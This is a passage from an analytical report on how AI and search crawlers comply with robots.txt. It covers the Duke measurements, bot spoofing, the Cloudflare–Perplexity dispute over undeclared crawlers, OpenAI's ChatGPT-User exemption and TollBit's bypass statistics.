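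Bytespider ignored both of the stricter files. When the file disallowed the whole site, Bytespider read it and fetched pages anyway, as it did in Liu and colleagues' test. PerplexityBot mostly complied until the site disallowed everything, but then about four in five of its requests were for disallowed pages. Kim and colleagues list it among the bots whose operators don't promise to comply, although Press Gazette reports that Perplexity says it respects robots.txt.

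Headless Chrome is the Chrome browser run by a program without a visible window. Anyone can use it, so its score covers many unrelated users. Its crawl-delay ratio of 0.036 is hardly surprising, because a browser that opens a page immediately requests its images and scripts too.

Its 0.278 for restricted paths probably doesn't reflect obedience either. The directory name /page-data is typical of sites built with Gatsby, a tool whose pages load data files from that directory in the background. Any program that runs a page's scripts would request some of those files even if it had never read robots.txt.

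OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User both obeyed a complete ban but broke a partial one. Under the file that blocked only some paths, about 1,870 of ChatGPT-User's 2,154 requests were for disallowed pages. ClaudeBot and Amazonbot followed the same file perfectly, so it was readable.

In the two earlier tests, ChatGPT-User also obeyed a ban on a whole site but not a ban on a single directory. Together, the three experiments make it more likely that OpenAI's software handled rules for parts of a site badly, although they can't rule out that the program changed between tests. PPC Land reports that OpenAI has since removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply, so ChatGPT-User's perfect score is mainly evidence of how it behaved in the past.

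### Do bots obey stricter rules less?

The averages support the headline, but they depend heavily on which bots one includes and how one weights them. Kim and colleagues sorted the bots into nine categories and weighted each bot by its number of requests. Under full disallow, two categories, search engine crawlers and "Other", make up 59% of the weight.

The "Other" category scored 0.016. It includes Python-requests, Go-http-client and Axios, which are libraries that programmers use to download pages. Each name identifies the tool but doesn't identify who is using it. These tools work whether or not someone adds a robots.txt check, as with the GPT app fetchers in Liu and colleagues' test.

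The search engine category averaged 0.186 under full disallow, lower than any of the five search engine crawlers in the individual results. Four of them, including Huawei's PetalBot and the Czech search engine Seznam's crawler, scored at least 0.929, and the fifth, from the Russian company Yandex, scored 0.363. The category must therefore also contain other crawlers with very low scores. These are most likely Googlebot, bingbot and BaiduSpider, which the university had exempted. If so, visits that robots.txt explicitly allowed were counted as violations in the average.

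Across Kim and colleagues' three AI categories (AI assistants, AI search crawlers and AI data scrapers), average compliance weighted by requests was about 0.78 for crawl delay, 0.32 for restricted paths and 0.72 for full disallow. AI bots therefore complied with the full disallow more than twice as well as with the path restrictions, the opposite of the paper's headline finding.

These categories, however, contain fewer programs than their names suggest. The AI assistants' scores of 0.910, 0.131 and 1.000 are identical to ChatGPT-User's, so the row seems to describe only that program. Among the AI data scrapers, the table of individual results lists only ClaudeBot, GPTBot and Bytespider. Their average of 0.771 under full disallow doesn't describe any of them, because two obeyed completely and one barely obeyed.

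All 28 bots in the table fit that split. Under full disallow, 11 scored 0.929 or higher, and the other 17 scored 0.375 or lower. All 11 high scorers also did better under full disallow than under crawl delay. The average of 0.261 thus combines bots that largely stopped fetching pages with bots that largely carried on.

Bots whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt tended to score higher. Kim and colleagues found such a promise for 18 of the 28 bots, including all 11 high scorers. None of the ten bots without a known promise scored above 0.375.

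Seven bots had low scores even though their operators had promised to obey robots.txt. Two of these cases are doubtful, because the full-disallow file had a group that allowed Yandex's crawler, and Apple had a different reason to think Applebot was allowed. Three more, Iframely, MicrosoftPreview and SkypeUriPreview, fetch pages to preview links that people share. Their operators may see them as acting for a user and therefore outside the rules for crawlers, as OpenAI now describes ChatGPT-User. That leaves the crawlers of BrightEdge and DataForSEO, which sell data about search rankings.

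Who runs a bot and what they have promised therefore matter more than the strictness of the rule in predicting whether it will obey a total ban. This also helps explain why a commercial figure can differ so much from Kim and colleagues' average. According to Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard*, AI scrapers and data providers follow robots.txt 97.8% of the time. That figure leaves out the search engines, headless browsers and programming libraries that lower the Duke average. It is still well above the 0.771 that AI data scrapers scored at Duke, but a company could easily get that figure if it saw less of Bytespider or measured compliance with a different formula.

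### Why Applebot ignored the ban

Applebot complied in Liu and colleagues' test but scored 0.043 at Duke. The results probably differ because, according to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the instructions for Googlebot if robots.txt mentions Googlebot but not Applebot.

The two strictest Duke files fit that description because they had no group for Applebot and allowed Googlebot to fetch nearly everything. Applebot would therefore have followed Googlebot's rules and kept crawling. The files in the San Diego and Chicago test contained no such permissions for Applebot to use.

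Search Engine Roundtable's *Unique* described Apple's rule in December 2015, about a decade before Kim and colleagues' paper, so Apple did not introduce it to excuse the result. The article quotes John Mueller of Google, who said he knew of no other crawler that did something similar.

Applebot's low score is therefore poor evidence that Apple ignores robots.txt, but Applebot's behavior still doesn't conform to RFC 9309. Under that standard, it should have followed the asterisk group, which in the Duke file barred crawlers from the site. A site owner who allows Googlebot by name to stay in Google's results, and disallows everyone else, also lets in Applebot, and Apple may use the pages it collects to train its models. To prevent this, the owner has to add a group for Applebot, or for Applebot-Extended if they object only to training.

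### How often bots read the file again

A new rule has no effect until a bot reads it. While the crawl-delay file was in place, 9 of 34 bots never requested robots.txt. For each of the two stricter files, the count was 15 of 47. One of these bots was Google's image crawler, which may have used a copy that Googlebot had downloaded.

Kim and colleagues used three other sites in their logs to test how often bots return to robots.txt. These sites had identical files, with rules about an error page and a /secure directory. No bot broke these rules, but few would have had much reason to visit either place. The researchers divided each bot's record in the 40 days of logs into 12-hour windows, starting from its first request for robots.txt. A bot passed if it requested the file at least once in every window. They then repeated the test with longer windows, up to a week.

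Bots in some categories, such as archivers, consistently rechecked robots.txt within 12 hours if they read it at all. AI assistants and AI search crawlers were the least likely to recheck it, and fewer than 40% of them did so consistently even within a week. Kim and colleagues conclude that updating robots.txt often may not prevent scraping, particularly by AI bots.

However, the test can fail a bot that always has the current rules but visits irregularly. Suppose people ask an assistant about one of these sites on days 1, 10 and 11, and its fetcher reads robots.txt each time before it downloads anything. The fetcher fails the test because it requests nothing in the third week. Assistants' fetchers visit in response to users' questions, so there are probably many weeks when they request nothing from a small site. A better measure would be the age of a bot's copy of robots.txt when it fetches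 a page, which RFC 9309 limits to 24 hours.

ChatGPT-User's record in the main experiment suggests how misleading the weekly test could be. If the AI assistants row describes this program alone, it requested robots.txt 1,126 times, or about 80 times a day, during the two weeks under the full-disallow file, and fetched no pages. An owner who counted requests without separating robots.txt from pages might have concluded that the ban had failed.

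### Impostors in the logs

Several well-known bots had high but imperfect scores, and Kim and colleagues wondered whether impostors were responsible. Someone trying to get past a ban has good reason to use Googlebot's name, because many robots.txt files give Googlebot special permission and site owners hesitate to block it.

To look for spoofing, the researchers compared each bot's name with the network (ASN) its requests came from. Most well-known bots use one network almost exclusively. At Duke, 99.76% of the requests under GPTBot's name came from a Microsoft network, and 99.62% of those under Googlebot's name came from Google. As a rule of thumb, if more than 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, the team treated requests under the same name from any other network as suspect.

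This flagged 18 bots. Each network sent fewer than five suspect requests on average. BaiduSpider had the most, with 381 suspect requests out of 15,132 (2.5%). Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103 (0.4%), although the 33 came from about two dozen networks around the world, including home internet providers.

Spoofing on this scale explains very little of the non-compliance. Googlebot scored 0.65 for crawl delay, which means that about 35% of the gaps between its requests were too short, and 33 stray requests could not have produced that many short gaps. The simpler explanation is that the real Googlebot ignores Crawl-delay.

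The heuristic can also flag genuine crawlers as spoofed. The software company Ahrefs runs AhrefsBot mainly from the French hosting provider OVH, and the heuristic flagged the crawler because some of its requests came from another network, which is registered to Ahrefs. Bingbot's list of suspect networks also includes one that belongs to Microsoft. Most of the suspect BaiduSpider requests came from other Chinese telecommunications networks, which Baidu might well use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prove spoofing, and that a company may have a contract with an unexpected provider.

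A more capable impostor would escape the test by renting a server in the same cloud as the genuine bot. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, found that spoofers often do this, and that some use IP addresses next to a crawler's official ones. Its analysts compared two weeks of traffic to customers' sites with the network details that AI companies publish. They classed as fake 5.7% of the requests made under AI crawlers' names, and about 16.7% of those made under the name ChatGPT-User.

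Duke's logs may contain fewer impostors than most, because the university uses lists of known addresses to filter out suspected ones before they reach its sites. The low rates there reflect this filtering as much as how common spoofing is.

Under full disallow, impostors can only lower a bot's score, unless they mostly request robots.txt. A fake GPTBot that fetched a single page would have lowered GPTBot's score to below 1.000. Impostors therefore can't have distorted the perfect scores of GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and ChatGPT-User, though those scores would not reflect any requests that the companies sent under other names.

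## The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity over undeclared crawlers

Perplexity AI runs an "answer engine", which retrieves web pages and uses a language model to write an answer with links to its sources. In the Duke experiment, its crawler PerplexityBot fetched disallowed pages under its own name. Several people have also accused the company of retrieving pages through visitors that site owners could not recognize as Perplexity's, which is harder to measure.

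### The first reports

In June 2024, the developer Robb Knight set his web server to refuse requests from AI bots by name. He then published a post about the block and asked Perplexity what the post was about. According to Knight's account, quoted in Gruber (2024), Perplexity gave an accurate summary with details it could not have guessed. It could not have used a copy from before the block, because Knight published the post afterward. The request for the post used the user-agent string of Chrome on Windows 10 and apparently came from addresses outside the ranges that Perplexity listed.

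Knight set up the same block for the technology site MacStories. According to MacStories' *Wired Confirms Perplexity Is Bypassing Efforts by Websites*, OpenAI's assistant got an error, as intended, but Perplexity reached the site without using its declared name.

Dhruv Mehrotra and Tim Marchman of Wired were investigating Perplexity at the same time. They created a new website, asked Perplexity to summarize it and watched the server log. An IP address that Perplexity had not published, and that Knight had also seen, visited the site immediately. The address belonged to Amazon's cloud, so the timing of the visit was much better evidence of Perplexity's involvement than the network was. The same address had visited sites belonging to Wired's publisher, Condé Nast, at least 822 times in three months. A Condé Nast engineer called this a large undercount because the company keeps only a fraction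 of its logs.

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, first told Wired that its reporters misunderstood how Perplexity and the internet work. Gizmodo's *Perplexity Is Reportedly Letting Its AI Break a Basic Rule* (2024) points out that he did not dispute the specific findings. In a later interview, Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations*, he said that the crawler belonged to an outside provider and that a nondisclosure agreement prevented him from naming it. He replied "It's complicated" when the interviewer asked whether Perplexity had told the provider to stop crawling Wired.

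Amazon reviewed Wired's findings because Perplexity used Amazon's cloud. Perplexity responded that the services it controlled were not crawling in any way that violated Amazon's terms (Hadero, 2024, *Amazon is reviewing reports that Perplexity AI is scraping online news content*). That response does not cover crawlers that a supplier controls.

If Srinivas was right, Perplexity's own crawler could obey robots.txt while the company still received disallowed pages from a supplier that didn't. Site owners would then face the same problem they have with the outside fetchers behind GPT apps.

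### Cloudflare's test

A year later, customers complained to Cloudflare that Perplexity still had their content, although they had disallowed it in robots.txt and could see that their blocks on its two declared bots, PerplexityBot and the user-triggered fetcher Perplexity-User, were working. Cloudflare published its investigation, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, on August 4, 2025.

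Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that, it said, nobody could have discovered publicly. Each domain's robots.txt file disallowed all bots, and a firewall rule blocked requests made under Perplexity's two declared user-agent names. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed information about their content.

Corral and colleagues report that Perplexity first tried to fetch pages under its declared name. When the firewall blocked it, requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. These requests rotated among several IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list and came from more than one network. The researchers also report that Perplexity ignored robots.txt and sometimes did not request it.

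Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to find the same visitor on other sites by its fingerprint, a set of technical traits that together distinguish one program's traffic from another's. The fingerprint matched 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, while Perplexity-User made 20 to 25 million a day under its own name. By Cloudflare's count, there was one undeclared request for every three to eight declared ones.

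When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared visitor as well, Perplexity turned to other sources, including other websites, and its answers no longer included details from the original pages. This is good evidence that the undeclared visitor had been supplying those details.

The team repeated the test with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt, found it was disallowed, and stopped. The team then removed the ban from robots.txt but served ChatGPT-User a block page, and it stopped again. No other visitor followed in either case.

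Cloudflare cited OpenAI as an example of good conduct on this basis. The company does not report testing a ban on a single directory, a type of rule ChatGPT-User had previously failed to obey. The comparison also predates Chen and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT-User no longer requested robots.txt.

### What an answer can prove

Anyone can fake a user-agent string, but Perplexity's answers come from its own product. If an answer contains text that exists on only one page, Perplexity must have obtained the text from that page, directly or through someone else, whatever user-agent string the visitor sent.

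This reasoning holds only if the text is too distinctive for a language model to guess from the domain name or the question, and if the page is unknown to anyone who might pass it on. The second condition is hard to guarantee because new domain names can appear in public logs of security certificates, where other crawlers may find them. One of those crawlers could ignore robots.txt and put the page into a search index that Perplexity uses. A request that arrives seconds after the question makes that explanation less likely, since an assistant with an indexed copy would not need to visit the page.

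Even when both conditions hold, the answer shows that Perplexity used the text, but not who fetched it. The answer would be the same whether Perplexity ran the browser itself, paid a service that runs browsers in the cloud, or bought the page from a company that crawls.

Intent is even harder to establish. Cloudflare describes the change of name and network as an attempt to get around site owners' wishes, and returning as Chrome after a refusal certainly looks deliberate. But a program that automatically tries one supplier after another until it gets the page could produce the same pattern of requests, even if nobody designed it to defeat robots.txt. In both cases, the page would be fetched despite the site owner's refusal.

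Nor does the test measure bulk crawling. Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about these particular domains, so the visits followed a user's question.

### Perplexity's reply

According to CyberScoop, Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer first told TechCrunch that Cloudflare's post was a "sales pitch", that the post's screenshots showed no content had been accessed, and that the bot "isn't even ours". The company then gave a longer reply with two main arguments.

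Perplexity's first argument was that its requests served users. A traditional crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Perplexity said its assistant fetches a page when a user's question requires it. Goodwin reports in *AI search fight* that Perplexity compared this to what a browser or email client does, and said that rules for traditional crawlers should not apply to such requests. Perplexity added that a company unable to tell an assistant from a malicious scraper should not decide which web traffic is legitimate.

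Perplexity also argued that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that the 3 to 6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, and were unrelated to Perplexity. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for specialized tasks, and for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also accused Cloudflare of concealing its methods and suggested that Cloudflare had wanted publicity at the expense of one of its customers.

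### Which claims the evidence supports

The published evidence fits Perplexity's claim that users prompted the requests, at least in Cloudflare's test. The declared user agent in Cloudflare's figures is Perplexity-User. But Perplexity also crawls in advance to build an index, as Fast Company Middle East described in 2024, so user prompts don't explain all its traffic.

The wider dispute over whether robots.txt should bind a program that acts for a user doesn't explain the change of name. Perplexity-User was already making more than 20 million requests a day for users under its own name. The customers who complained had also blocked those requests, as well as disallowing them in robots.txt. When a server refuses an email client, the client doesn't normally try again under another program's name.

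Perplexity's point about BrowserBase is a more serious challenge to Cloudflare's traffic estimate than to its test. If Perplexity used BrowserBase to fetch the test pages, Cloudflare might have built its fingerprint from BrowserBase's browsers, and the fingerprint would also have matched visits by BrowserBase's other customers. Cloudflare would then have been wrong to attribute all of those millions of requests to Perplexity, even though Perplexity did obtain the test pages through an undeclared visitor.

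By Perplexity's own figures, it accounted for at most 1.5% of that traffic (45,000 of 3 million requests), which could still amount to 16 million requests a year. The explanation also weakens Dwyer's statement that the bot wasn't Perplexity's, because Perplexity acknowledged sending some requests through the browsers, even if BrowserBase owns them.

Dwyer's claim that no content was accessed contradicts Cloudflare's account of the answers. The 2024 results make Cloudflare's account more believable, though they don't prove what happened on its domains. Perplexity had also given Knight details from a page that his server blocked its declared bot from accessing.

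Both companies could have settled much of this dispute by releasing records. Cloudflare published screenshots, two user-agent strings and a description of the test, but not full logs or an error rate for the fingerprint. A log of every request to the test domains, compared with the questions and complete answers, would show whether the Chrome visits consistently followed the questions. BrowserBase could compare the visitors' IP addresses with its own.

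Cloudflare could also repeat the experiment with a slightly different page for each visitor, for example by changing an invented number in the text. The number in Perplexity's answer would then show which request it came from.

Perplexity could publish its internal record of how it answered Cloudflare's questions, including any requests it passed to suppliers. BrowserBase's invoices would help check the figure of 45,000 requests a day. The evidence for undeclared retrieval is fairly strong, but without such records, the only evidence for its scale is one company's estimate, which another company denies.

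Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the outcome, as iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* notes. It sells bot management, and about a month before its post about Perplexity, it launched a campaign to give site owners more control over AI crawlers. On July 1, 2025, it also began a private trial of Pay Per Crawl, which lets sites charge crawlers for access. The post includes advice on which Cloudflare products block the undeclared crawler. Customers have more reason to buy such products if they believe that AI companies ignore robots.txt.

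Cloudflare sells a blocking service, which is a good reason to want independent checks, particularly of its traffic estimate, which relies entirely on its own detection system. It is a weaker reason to reject the basic finding, because Knight had no such service to sell and found much the same thing on his own server.

### Delisting and lawsuits

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots, the bots it recognizes as meeting its published policy. It also added the undeclared crawler's traits to a blocking rule that all customers can use, including those on free plans. Corral and colleagues expected the crawler's behavior to change as soon as their post appeared. If it did, repeating the test now would not show what Perplexity was doing in August 2025.

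Rajarshi Chowdhury reports in *terms.txt* that by 2026, verified status no longer guaranteed a bot access by default, and that Cloudflare could revoke the status if the bot abused site owners' signals about content use. Cloudflare's undated directory entry for Perplexity-User gives an address for the keys used to check signed requests. Signatures don't help identify the sender of an unsigned request labeled as coming from Chrome.

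Publishers have taken similar accusations to court. In August 2025, Nikkei and another Japanese news publisher sued Perplexity, alleging, among other things, that it had ignored robots.txt when it copied and stored their articles. Fortune (2025) reports that Perplexity says it respects requests made through robots.txt. Amazon has separately sued Perplexity over its browser.

Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) contains another test with a hidden page. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three sellers of scraping or proxy services: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that the three sellers collect its users' posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity is a customer of at least one of them. SerpApi listed Perplexity as a customer on its website.

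According to Reddit, Perplexity promised in May 2024 to respect Reddit's robots.txt, and Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold. To find out where the text was coming from, Reddit created a post that only Google's search crawler could reach. The post appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

Cloudflare had tried to rule out search indexes by using domains that no search engine knew, whereas Reddit deliberately left only the search-index route open. If Reddit is right, its origin logs would contain only a permitted visit from Google. Perplexity could then use the posts and still keep its promise about robots.txt, because its own crawler would never need to visit Reddit. However, the test does not show which supplier was involved, and a company outside the lawsuit could have sold Perplexity the same search results.

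According to figures Reddit also obtained from Google by subpoena, the three sellers made about 3.1 billion automated retrievals of search results pages with Reddit content over 13 days in July 2025. That total covers all the sellers' customers, with no separate number for Perplexity. Cloudflare's estimate would have the same limitation if the fingerprint matched everyone who used BrowserBase.

Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that merely buying scraped data did not make it liable and that a long "daisy chain" separated it from the alleged wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main claims, which concern circumvention of technical protections for copyrighted work, proceed. He dismissed Reddit's state-law claims of unfair competition and unjust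 enrichment, Mealey's' *Judge* (2026) reports.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Engelmayer has not found that Perplexity used scraped search results. If the case continues, Reddit can demand documents about what Perplexity bought from its suppliers. Cloudflare and Perplexity never published records of that kind in their own dispute.

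## Publisher traffic logs and the ChatGPT-User exemption

OpenAI's ChatGPT-User includes its name in every request, so publishers can find its visits in their server logs without the inference needed in the Perplexity dispute. The logs don't show whether robots.txt applies to those visits. OpenAI used to tell site owners that it did, but now says the rules "may not apply" because a person asked for the page.

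### When OpenAI changed its policy

PPC Land reports that OpenAI edited its crawler documentation on December 9, 2025, to remove the promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. Pieter Serraris, a consultant, noticed the edit. In controlled tests in late 2024 and early 2025, ChatGPT-User had obeyed bans on whole sites but violated bans on parts of a site. By the fall of 2026, it had stopped requesting robots.txt.

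The evidence about OpenAI's position earlier in 2025 is mixed. TollBit is a company that monitors AI bots for publishers and sells the bots access to their pages. Its *State of the Bots* report for the second quarter of 2025, published that September, said that OpenAI respected robots.txt and let site owners disallow "any or all of its crawlers". But TollBit had used the same sentence in its report for the last quarter of 2024, so it may not have checked the policy again. In mid-2025, the notes to an episode of The Media Copilot, a podcast about AI and journalism, already said that Meta, OpenAI and Google had "essentially given themselves permission to ignore robots.txt".

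ChatGPT-User was probably already fetching pages from sites that disallowed it while OpenAI was still promising that it wouldn't. In the last quarter of 2025, 42% of its requests went to sites that explicitly disallowed it, according to TollBit data in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. OpenAI's old wording stood until December 8, for the first 69 of the quarter's 92 days. If ChatGPT-User had obeyed every ban until then and sent every later request to a site that disallowed it, the share for the quarter would have been only about 25%, unless its traffic surged in December.

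### What five companies say

OpenAI is not alone in claiming an exemption for requests that users start:

| Company | User-triggered fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" | Since December 9, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Respects the file | Clarified February 25, 2026 |
| Google | Google-Agent and others | Generally ignore the file | Google-Agent added March 20, 2026 |
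| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores the file | As reported in August 2026 |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | May bypass the file | As reported in September 2025 |

The entry for Meta comes from TollBit, and the others come from PPC Land and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. All the companies except Anthropic give the same reason, that a person initiated the request.

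TollBit's logs weakly support Anthropic's statement. When TollBit asked Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to visit a test page in 2025, Claude-User checked robots.txt before it fetched the page. The file didn't disallow any bots, so the test doesn't show whether Claude-User would have obeyed a rule that blocked it.

Anthropic's policy puts Claude at a disadvantage, because Claude can't open some pages that a rival assistant will fetch regardless. So far the disadvantage seems fairly small. Among the sites TollBit monitors, only 9% in Europe and 26% in North America disallowed Claude-User in the first half of 2026. If many more publishers disallowed it, Anthropic would have a stronger commercial reason to adopt OpenAI's position.

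OpenAI still lets site owners use robots.txt to control OAI-SearchBot, the crawler behind ChatGPT's search feature. If a publisher disallows every OpenAI user agent, its site drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, except as a navigational link, but ChatGPT-User may still fetch its pages.

### Does robots.txt cover an assistant's fetcher?

The case for an exemption is based on a comparison with browsers. Chrome doesn't check robots.txt before it opens a page, and people don't expect it to, because a person chose the page and is going to read it. That person might also use a program to translate the page or read it aloud, and a program that summarizes it is not obviously different.

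The text of RFC 9309 leaves room for this argument. The standard was written for "automatic clients known as crawlers". Its introduction describes a browser as a client that displays a web page, and its example of an automated client is a search engine's crawler. ChatGPT-User fits neither description well. It passes a page's text to a language model, and the person sees what the model writes instead of the page. It also doesn't roam the web building an index. The RFC came out two months before ChatGPT, so Koster and his co-authors had little reason to address the case.

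Whether ChatGPT-User acts more like a browser or a crawler depends largely on who picked the page. If a user pastes an article's address into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, the fetcher does roughly what a browser would do. If the user asks which dishwasher to buy and the assistant opens eight reviews, the assistant picked the pages, and the user may never learn which ones it read. Selecting pages automatically is a large part of what defines a crawler. Both kinds of request use the name ChatGPT-User, so a site owner can't write a rule that allows only pasted addresses.

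Publishers also object that the fetch replaces a visit. A person who opens an article in Chrome may see advertisements or buy a subscription, but a fetcher does neither. In the second quarter of 2025, TollBit counted 135 real-time fetches by AI applications for every human visitor the applications sent. By the fourth quarter, the share of fetches that led to a visit had fallen from 0.8% to 0.27%, or about one visitor for every 370 fetches. AI applications supplied 0.12% of the publishers' referrals and Google supplied 80.5%, according to TollBit (2026).

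These numbers don't measure how many visits publishers lost. If an assistant reads ten pages for one answer and the user clicks on one link, nine of the ten fetches lead to no visit, even though the user clicked through. Some people who ask an assistant a question would never have visited any of the sites. Still, with one visitor per 370 fetches, it is hard to argue that publishers get from assistants what they used to get from search engines.

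### One fetch, many readers

In 2025, TollBit ran an experiment that found another difference between AI assistants and a browser. It built one-page websites that displayed a jumbled code, which changed every second, and asked several assistants to report the latest code. Because each code was unique to one moment, TollBit could tell from the answer when the assistant had obtained the page, and it could check the server log to confirm whether the assistant had visited.

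ChatGPT returned the same code for about 30 minutes, including to other accounts. Google's Gemini reused a page for about 15 minutes, but only for the user who had asked for it. Claude fetched the page once and was still giving every account the old code when the test ended more than 16 days later. TollBit ran more than 500 prompts for ChatGPT and more than 200 each for Gemini and Claude. It warned that companies could change this behavior quickly.

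When ChatGPT answers a second user from a copy fetched for the first, the second user causes no request to the site. A browser also keeps copies, but they serve the person who uses that browser, so sharing copies between users makes ChatGPT look more like a small, short-lived search index. Reuse spares the publisher's server some work, and many companies have long run shared caches for the same reason. But it weakens the claim that each fetch is equivalent to one person visiting the site.

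ChatGPT-User is most like a browser when it fetches a page that the user named and the assistant discards afterward. OpenAI's exemption is much broader, covering everything ChatGPT-User fetches, including pages the software selected and copies it later reuses.

### TollBit's count of disallowed requests

TollBit has the longest published series on how often AI bots request pages that publishers have disallowed. In 2024 and 2025, the share rose about ninefold:

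| Period | AI requests that bypassed robots.txt | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | 9,713,100 of 294,102,061 |
| January to March 2025 | 12.9% | More than 26 million in March alone |
| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | 42% for ChatGPT-User |

The figures for early 2025 come from TollBit's *AI Scraping Is On The Rise* (2025), and those for late 2025 from Digiday. The share almost quadrupled in one quarter, barely moved in the next, and then more than doubled by the end of the year.

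The numerator is the number of requests AI bots made for pages that the site's robots.txt disallowed for them. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, even if the bot's operator doesn't accept that the rule applies. The count also includes requests from bots still using an old copy of the file. TollBit acknowledges this and notes that most AI companies say they need 24 to 72 hours to register a change.

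The denominator is all requests from identified AI bots, including requests to sites whose owners had no objection to them. TollBit's numbers for late 2024 confirm this. Its sites received an average of 2,056,658 AI requests each that quarter. Multiplying that average by 143 gives 294,102,094, almost exactly the total in the table, so the total must cover all of the roughly 143 sites in the sample.

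The 42% for ChatGPT-User is the share of all its requests that went to sites explicitly disallowing it. The other 58% went to sites without such a rule, so they don't show that it obeyed robots.txt. A fetcher that ignored robots.txt entirely would also have a figure of 42% if that share of its requests happened to go to sites that disallowed it.

### How the share can rise when no bot changes

Suppose there are 100 sites and two bots. A fetcher ignores robots.txt and sends ten requests to each site. A crawler obeys robots.txt and sends ten requests to each site that allows it. At first, ten of the sites disallow both bots:

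```
fetcher:  1,000 requests, 100 of them disallowed
crawler:    900 requests, none disallowed
share:      100 / 1,900 = 5.3%
```

Then another 30 sites add the same rule:

```
fetcher:  1,000 requests, 400 of them disallowed
crawler:    600 requests, none disallowed
share:      400 / 1,600 = 25%
```

The share has risen almost fivefold, although neither bot has changed its behavior. It rose because the fetcher now encounters more rules, and because the crawler complies with them, which has reduced the total.

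A similar effect probably explains part of TollBit's increase. Publishers were adding rules throughout the period, and by June 2025, 73% of one group of TollBit's sites disallowed GPTBot. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, requests from training crawlers also fell by around 15%, while those from real-time fetchers rose by around 33%. Most of the large companies exempt their fetchers from robots.txt, so that shift alone would raise the share.

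TollBit's sample also grew from about 143 sites in late 2024 to 3,906 publishers in the first half of 2026. Adding publishers with stricter robots.txt files could raise the percentage in a single quarter. TollBit could avoid most of these problems by following a fixed set of sites and comparing each bot's requests before and after a site disallowed it, much as the Duke researchers did with one site.

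TollBit recorded 9.7 million requests for disallowed pages in a quarter when, it says, every AI developer with a published policy claimed to respect robots.txt. TollBit's series is good evidence that such requests are common and that publishers receive more of them than in 2024, but weak evidence that any given bot has become less likely to obey robots.txt.

### Missing names and false names

TollBit identified bots by their user-agent strings in its first report, so its counts could include impostors. In traffic studied by HUMAN Security, about one in six requests under ChatGPT-User's name was fake. If the same were true of TollBit's sites, and every fake request had gone to a site that disallowed ChatGPT-User, the figure for the genuine fetcher would drop from 42% to about 30%. This is only a rough check because the two companies studied different sites, but it suggests that impostors can't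 explain most of the result.

A larger gap in the bypass figures is that they can't include requests from bots that don't identify themselves. TollBit estimated that in late 2024 the average site received 1.89 million requests from such scrapers, nearly as many as from identified AI bots. A company that switched from a declared fetcher to an undeclared one would therefore seem to comply better.

TollBit saw further evidence of hidden scraping in sites that received more visitors through Perplexity's links than requests from its declared crawler. In the second half of 2024, one site recorded 545 requests from the crawler and 10,382 visitors through the links. TollBit considered undeclared bots the most plausible explanation, but its later caching experiment suggests another, because an assistant that stores a page can cite it in many answers after fetching it once. The tests by Knight, Wired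 and Cloudflare are better evidence that Perplexity used undeclared bots.

Like Cloudflare, TollBit sells a remedy for the problem it measures. It gives publishers free analytics, including a count of robots.txt bypasses, and offers a paywall that redirects bots to a page with a price. Its customers are also probably more worried about AI bots than the average site owner. The raw counts come from server traffic, and publishers can check them against their own logs, so TollBit's commercial interest is more a reason to be careful with its interpretation than to dismiss the numbers.

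### The European figure of 15%

In August 2026, Search Engine Journal reported that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers had reached disallowed addresses on European sites, according to TollBit's *State of the Bots* report for the first half of the year. That is lower than the 30% for late 2025, but it does not show that compliance improved, because the newer figure covers only one region and, at least in name, only fetchers.

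It is unclear whether the 15% is a share of bots or of requests. TollBit's wording literally means 15% of bots, but its summary for early 2025 described the rise from 3.3% to 12.9% as an increase in the "share of bots" ignoring robots.txt, although the 3.3% was a share of requests. The new figure may well be a share of requests too. It is also unclear which category of bots the figure covers, because this part of the report includes Bytespider, which TollBit had earlier classed as a training crawler.

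The share of sites on which a bot reached disallowed pages is more informative. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot, the fetcher of the search company You.com, each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly named them, with ChatGPT-User doing so on the most sites. This share includes only sites with a relevant rule, so sites that never disallowed the bot can't lower it. But one request is enough to count a site, and a bot that never visited a site would appear to have obeyed its rules.

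ChatGPT-User ranks first partly because it is well known. More sites disallow it than any other AI fetcher, so more of its requests can count as violations. Only 13% of the European sites disallowed Perplexity-User, half the North American rate. As PPC Land points out, a newer fetcher may have a low count only because few publishers have heard of it.

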